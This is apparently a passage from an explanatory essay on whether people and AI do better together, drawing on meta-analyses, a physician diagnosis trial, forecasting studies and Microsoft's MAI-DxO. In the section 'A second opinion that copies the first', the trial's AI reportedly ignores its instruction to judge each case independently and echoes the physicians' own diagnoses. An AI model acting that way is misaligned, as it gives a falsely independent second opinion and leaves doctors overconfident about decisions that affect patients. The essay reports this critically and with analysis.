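By a rough calculation, the difference came from how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Suppose people and the AI make their mistakes independently, and the final answer is right whenever both are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. Exactly one of them would then be right about 48% of the reviews and 36% of the birds. In those cases, people must have chosen the right answer 86% of the time for the birds but only 60% for the reviews, where always following the AI would have been right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are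 better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

### Hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, pools a much larger set of results. AI agents search for experiments, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size, g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

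| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI only |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. So AI usually helps people, but on average a person and AI do worse together than the better of the two does alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

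There is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation, because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because it uses the higher of two measured scores, which luck is more likely to have raised.

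Results also vary widely around these averages. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of those systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The losses are therefore evidence against that arrangement, and other ways of dividing the work might do better. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task tended to show more synergy (p = 0.031).

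In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with AI explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But this comparison is between separate experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models, easier tasks or more capable participants. Crowdworkers, for example, gained less from AI than other participants did. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, didn't correct for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory.

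Even if explanations caused the larger gains, they may have done so only by persuading people to follow a stronger model. That is mostly what happened in the loan experiment, where every group still did worse than the model.

### A trial with 70 physicians

Dialogue might produce synergy where a plain recommendation does not. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. They ran the study because, in an earlier trial, physicians using ordinary GPT-4 had done worse than GPT-4 alone and not significantly better than physicians without it.

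The 70 participants, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

In one group, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, which was supposed to form its own opinion. The AI next produced a table showing where the two opinions agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could discuss this with the AI before keeping or revising their answers. In the other group, 27 physicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own and could ask for the comparison afterwards.

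| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI's opinion second | 82% |
| AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The published abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, but the results section gives 87%. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, has the same discrepancy. With either figure, people using the AI scored higher than people without it but lower than the AI alone. The AI's lead could be due to chance, since its average came from only 30 responses.

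The gain over ordinary resources is large, but part of it may come from looking at the case a second time. The physicians who consulted the AI second averaged 75% on their first answers and 82% after consulting it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

It is also unclear how much the conversation contributed. Fourteen of these 43 physicians never discussed anything with the AI, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its output. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, but the two trials tested different physicians. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

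### A second opinion that copies the first

The AI had instructions to analyze each case before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues suspected that it was not doing so, and compared its diagnoses with the physicians' in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI received only the case, its list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. When it also received the physician's answers, this rose to 48%. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The check was unplanned and covered two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is hard to explain unless the physicians' answers influenced the AI's.

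A second opinion is meant to catch mistakes in the first, so copying the first defeats its purpose. Suppose, as in the earlier example of two signals, that a doctor is right about 75% of patients and a model about 90%. If the model judges independently, it will contradict a mistaken doctor 90% of the time. If it copies the doctor's answer in half of all cases, that falls to 45%.

Agreement also becomes weaker evidence when the model copies the doctor. If the doctor and the model independently judge a patient to be ill, the probability of illness is 96%. If the model copies the doctor half the time, it is 84%, and if the model always copies, it is 75%, the same as with the doctor's judgment alone. A doctor who doesn't know about the copying will be too confident when the model agrees.

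A hospital could prevent this by running the model on the case before giving it the doctor's answer. The doctor should also answer before seeing the model's opinion, because people, too, can be drawn toward the first opinion they see.

### When a weaker partner helps

A less accurate partner can still help if it is right in some cases where the stronger one is wrong, either because it has information the other lacks or because it makes different mistakes with the same information.

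Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, paired 30 medical students with GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and found that the two together could beat the model alone. Each partner answered pediatric exam questions alone, and then they discussed some of the questions by text and answered again. In the 26 pairs where the model was the stronger partner, its accuracy on the discussed questions rose from 77.4% to 83.0%.

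The weaker partner was most useful when the stronger one had low confidence. The researchers measured the model's confidence by running each question ten times and counting how often it gave the same answer. The stronger partner's confidence was low on 19% of the discussed questions. On those questions, the stronger partner was right 24.5% of the time and the weaker partner 67.0%. In one conversation, a student supplied a rule about prescribing for children, and the model dropped its wrong answer. In another, a student who had the right answer gave in to the model, which was confident in a wrong one.

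The students chose which questions to discuss, and these were harder than average for both the students and the model, so the gain may not apply to ordinary questions. When students looked at the model's answer without discussing it, the model was right 90.1% of the time and the students' final answers were right 90.8% of the time.

Pairs of newer models gained nothing from dialogue, and the better model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%. The other model was not more accurate at any level of the better model's confidence, so it had little to contribute.

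### How much shared error is too much?

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, calculate how far errors can overlap before a second forecast stops being a safe addition. They imagine a person who knows how noisy their own forecasts are, but not exactly how well the AI's forecasts follow the truth. Giving the AI's forecast some positive weight is guaranteed to reduce the person's squared error only if

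c < d × N / V

Here d is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and c is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's errors. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.) V is the variance of the person's forecasts, and N is the part of that variance that is noise.

If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to cancel, c is zero or negative, and any AI whose output is positively correlated with the truth will help. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI or the noisier the person's judgments must be for the AI to help. Someone who knew all these quantities exactly could benefit from any information the AI added, but few users know them for a new model or a new task.

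The same algebra applies with the roles reversed, when a person might improve a stronger model. Suppose a model's estimates of how long patients will stay in hospital are typically off by 3 days, and a doctor's by 5. If each estimate is the true length plus an error, giving some weight to the doctor's estimate can improve on the model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 3/5, or 0.6. The table shows the typical error, in days, for the best weighted average of the two estimates and for a plain average.

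| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the doctor | Error with the best weight | Error with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 31% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 26% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 3.0 | 3.6 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the doctor's estimate still adds information, but a plain average is worse than the model's 3 days. The doctor's estimate helps only if it gets a small enough weight. Exchanging forecasts until both sides agree is one way to find a good weight, but people would have to respond to the model's forecasts much better than they did in the experiments described earlier.

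Byun and Wilder also measured the correlation between the errors of people and language models. It was 0.216 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 for ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. The second figure may not apply to good forecasters, because the reported errors are 0.514 for the people and 0.451 for the model, while someone who gave every event a 50% chance would have an average squared error of at most 0.25.

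Instructing the model to think differently from people rarely made the errors cancel. It worked only once, when the model was asked to take a contrarian view of the social science experiments, which changed the correlation to −0.338. The best safe combination then had a squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the people's forecasts after a statistical correction.

### When the model is far ahead

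A person has less to add as the model's lead in accuracy grows. In October 2026, Microsoft published tests of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents check each other's conclusions, order tests and revise their diagnosis. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard published cases, while general physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

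Suppose a physician reviewed the system's diagnoses of the hard cases, and the physician's mistakes were independent of the system's. Only the physician would be right in about 6% of cases, and only the system in 53%. A physician who corrected every system mistake in that 6% would still lower overall accuracy if they wrongly overrode more than 11% of the diagnoses in the 53%. If the two tended to miss the same cases, the physician could correct even fewer of the system's mistakes.

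This comparison doesn't show how the system would perform in a hospital. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the researchers selected the cases, simulated the exchanges in writing, and measured correct diagnoses but not what happened to patients. If a record lacked a test result, the simulation could generate a made-up one. The physicians were generalists working without the system, so the comparison didn't measure what a specialist might add. Microsoft plans a study with real patients in Boston.

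In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel, Khosla and two colleagues conclude that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians with AI. They limit this claim to mental work such as taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing treatment. They argue that once AI is consistently better, people who try to correct it will probably make its results worse. One of the four runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI, according to the medical information service epocrates.

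Their argument fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two. But those results are averages over people who could intervene on any case. A doctor who intervened only when they had information the model lacked, such as a symptom missing from the record, might still do better than the model alone. The physicians' trial doesn't settle this, because it found no significant difference between the AI alone and physicians using it.

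### Reasons to keep people that accuracy leaves out

The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". The association cites human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of the technology as reasons. Some of these would hold even if physicians never made a diagnosis more accurate.

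Somebody has to decide what the model is for. The unrepaired pneumonia model is useful to an insurer but dangerous for a hospital to rely on, and no accuracy score can determine which purpose it should serve. Patients also differ in how much risk they will accept to stay at home, so the most accurate forecast doesn't determine the best treatment.

Someone must also be responsible when a recommendation causes harm. epocrates notes that current regulations and liability rules assume a supervising human. This is a reason to have a person or an organization answer for the system, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every recommendation. A doctor who can't tell when the model is wrong would be blamed for harm they couldn't prevent.

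The strongest reason to keep a person involved is that conditions change. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, observe that researchers can measure synergy only after they know the right answers. It may disappear when the model or the patients change. The same is true of a model's lead over people. If a hospital stopped sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, more of them would die, but the pneumonia model would keep rating them as low risk. A doctor who knew about the new policy could object before the deaths appeared in the records.

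Ferrario and colleagues add that a gain in average accuracy can hide worse results for some groups of patients, and can take more time and effort than it is worth.

These reasons support giving people work other than second-guessing each recommendation. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, recommend that people focus on specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing systems. For example, hospital staff could choose what the model predicts, check its results for different groups of patients, and suspend it when treatment policies change.

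People who supervise a model need enough skill to notice when it fails, and they may lose that skill if they rarely practice. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics note that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the doctors may not have lost any skill.
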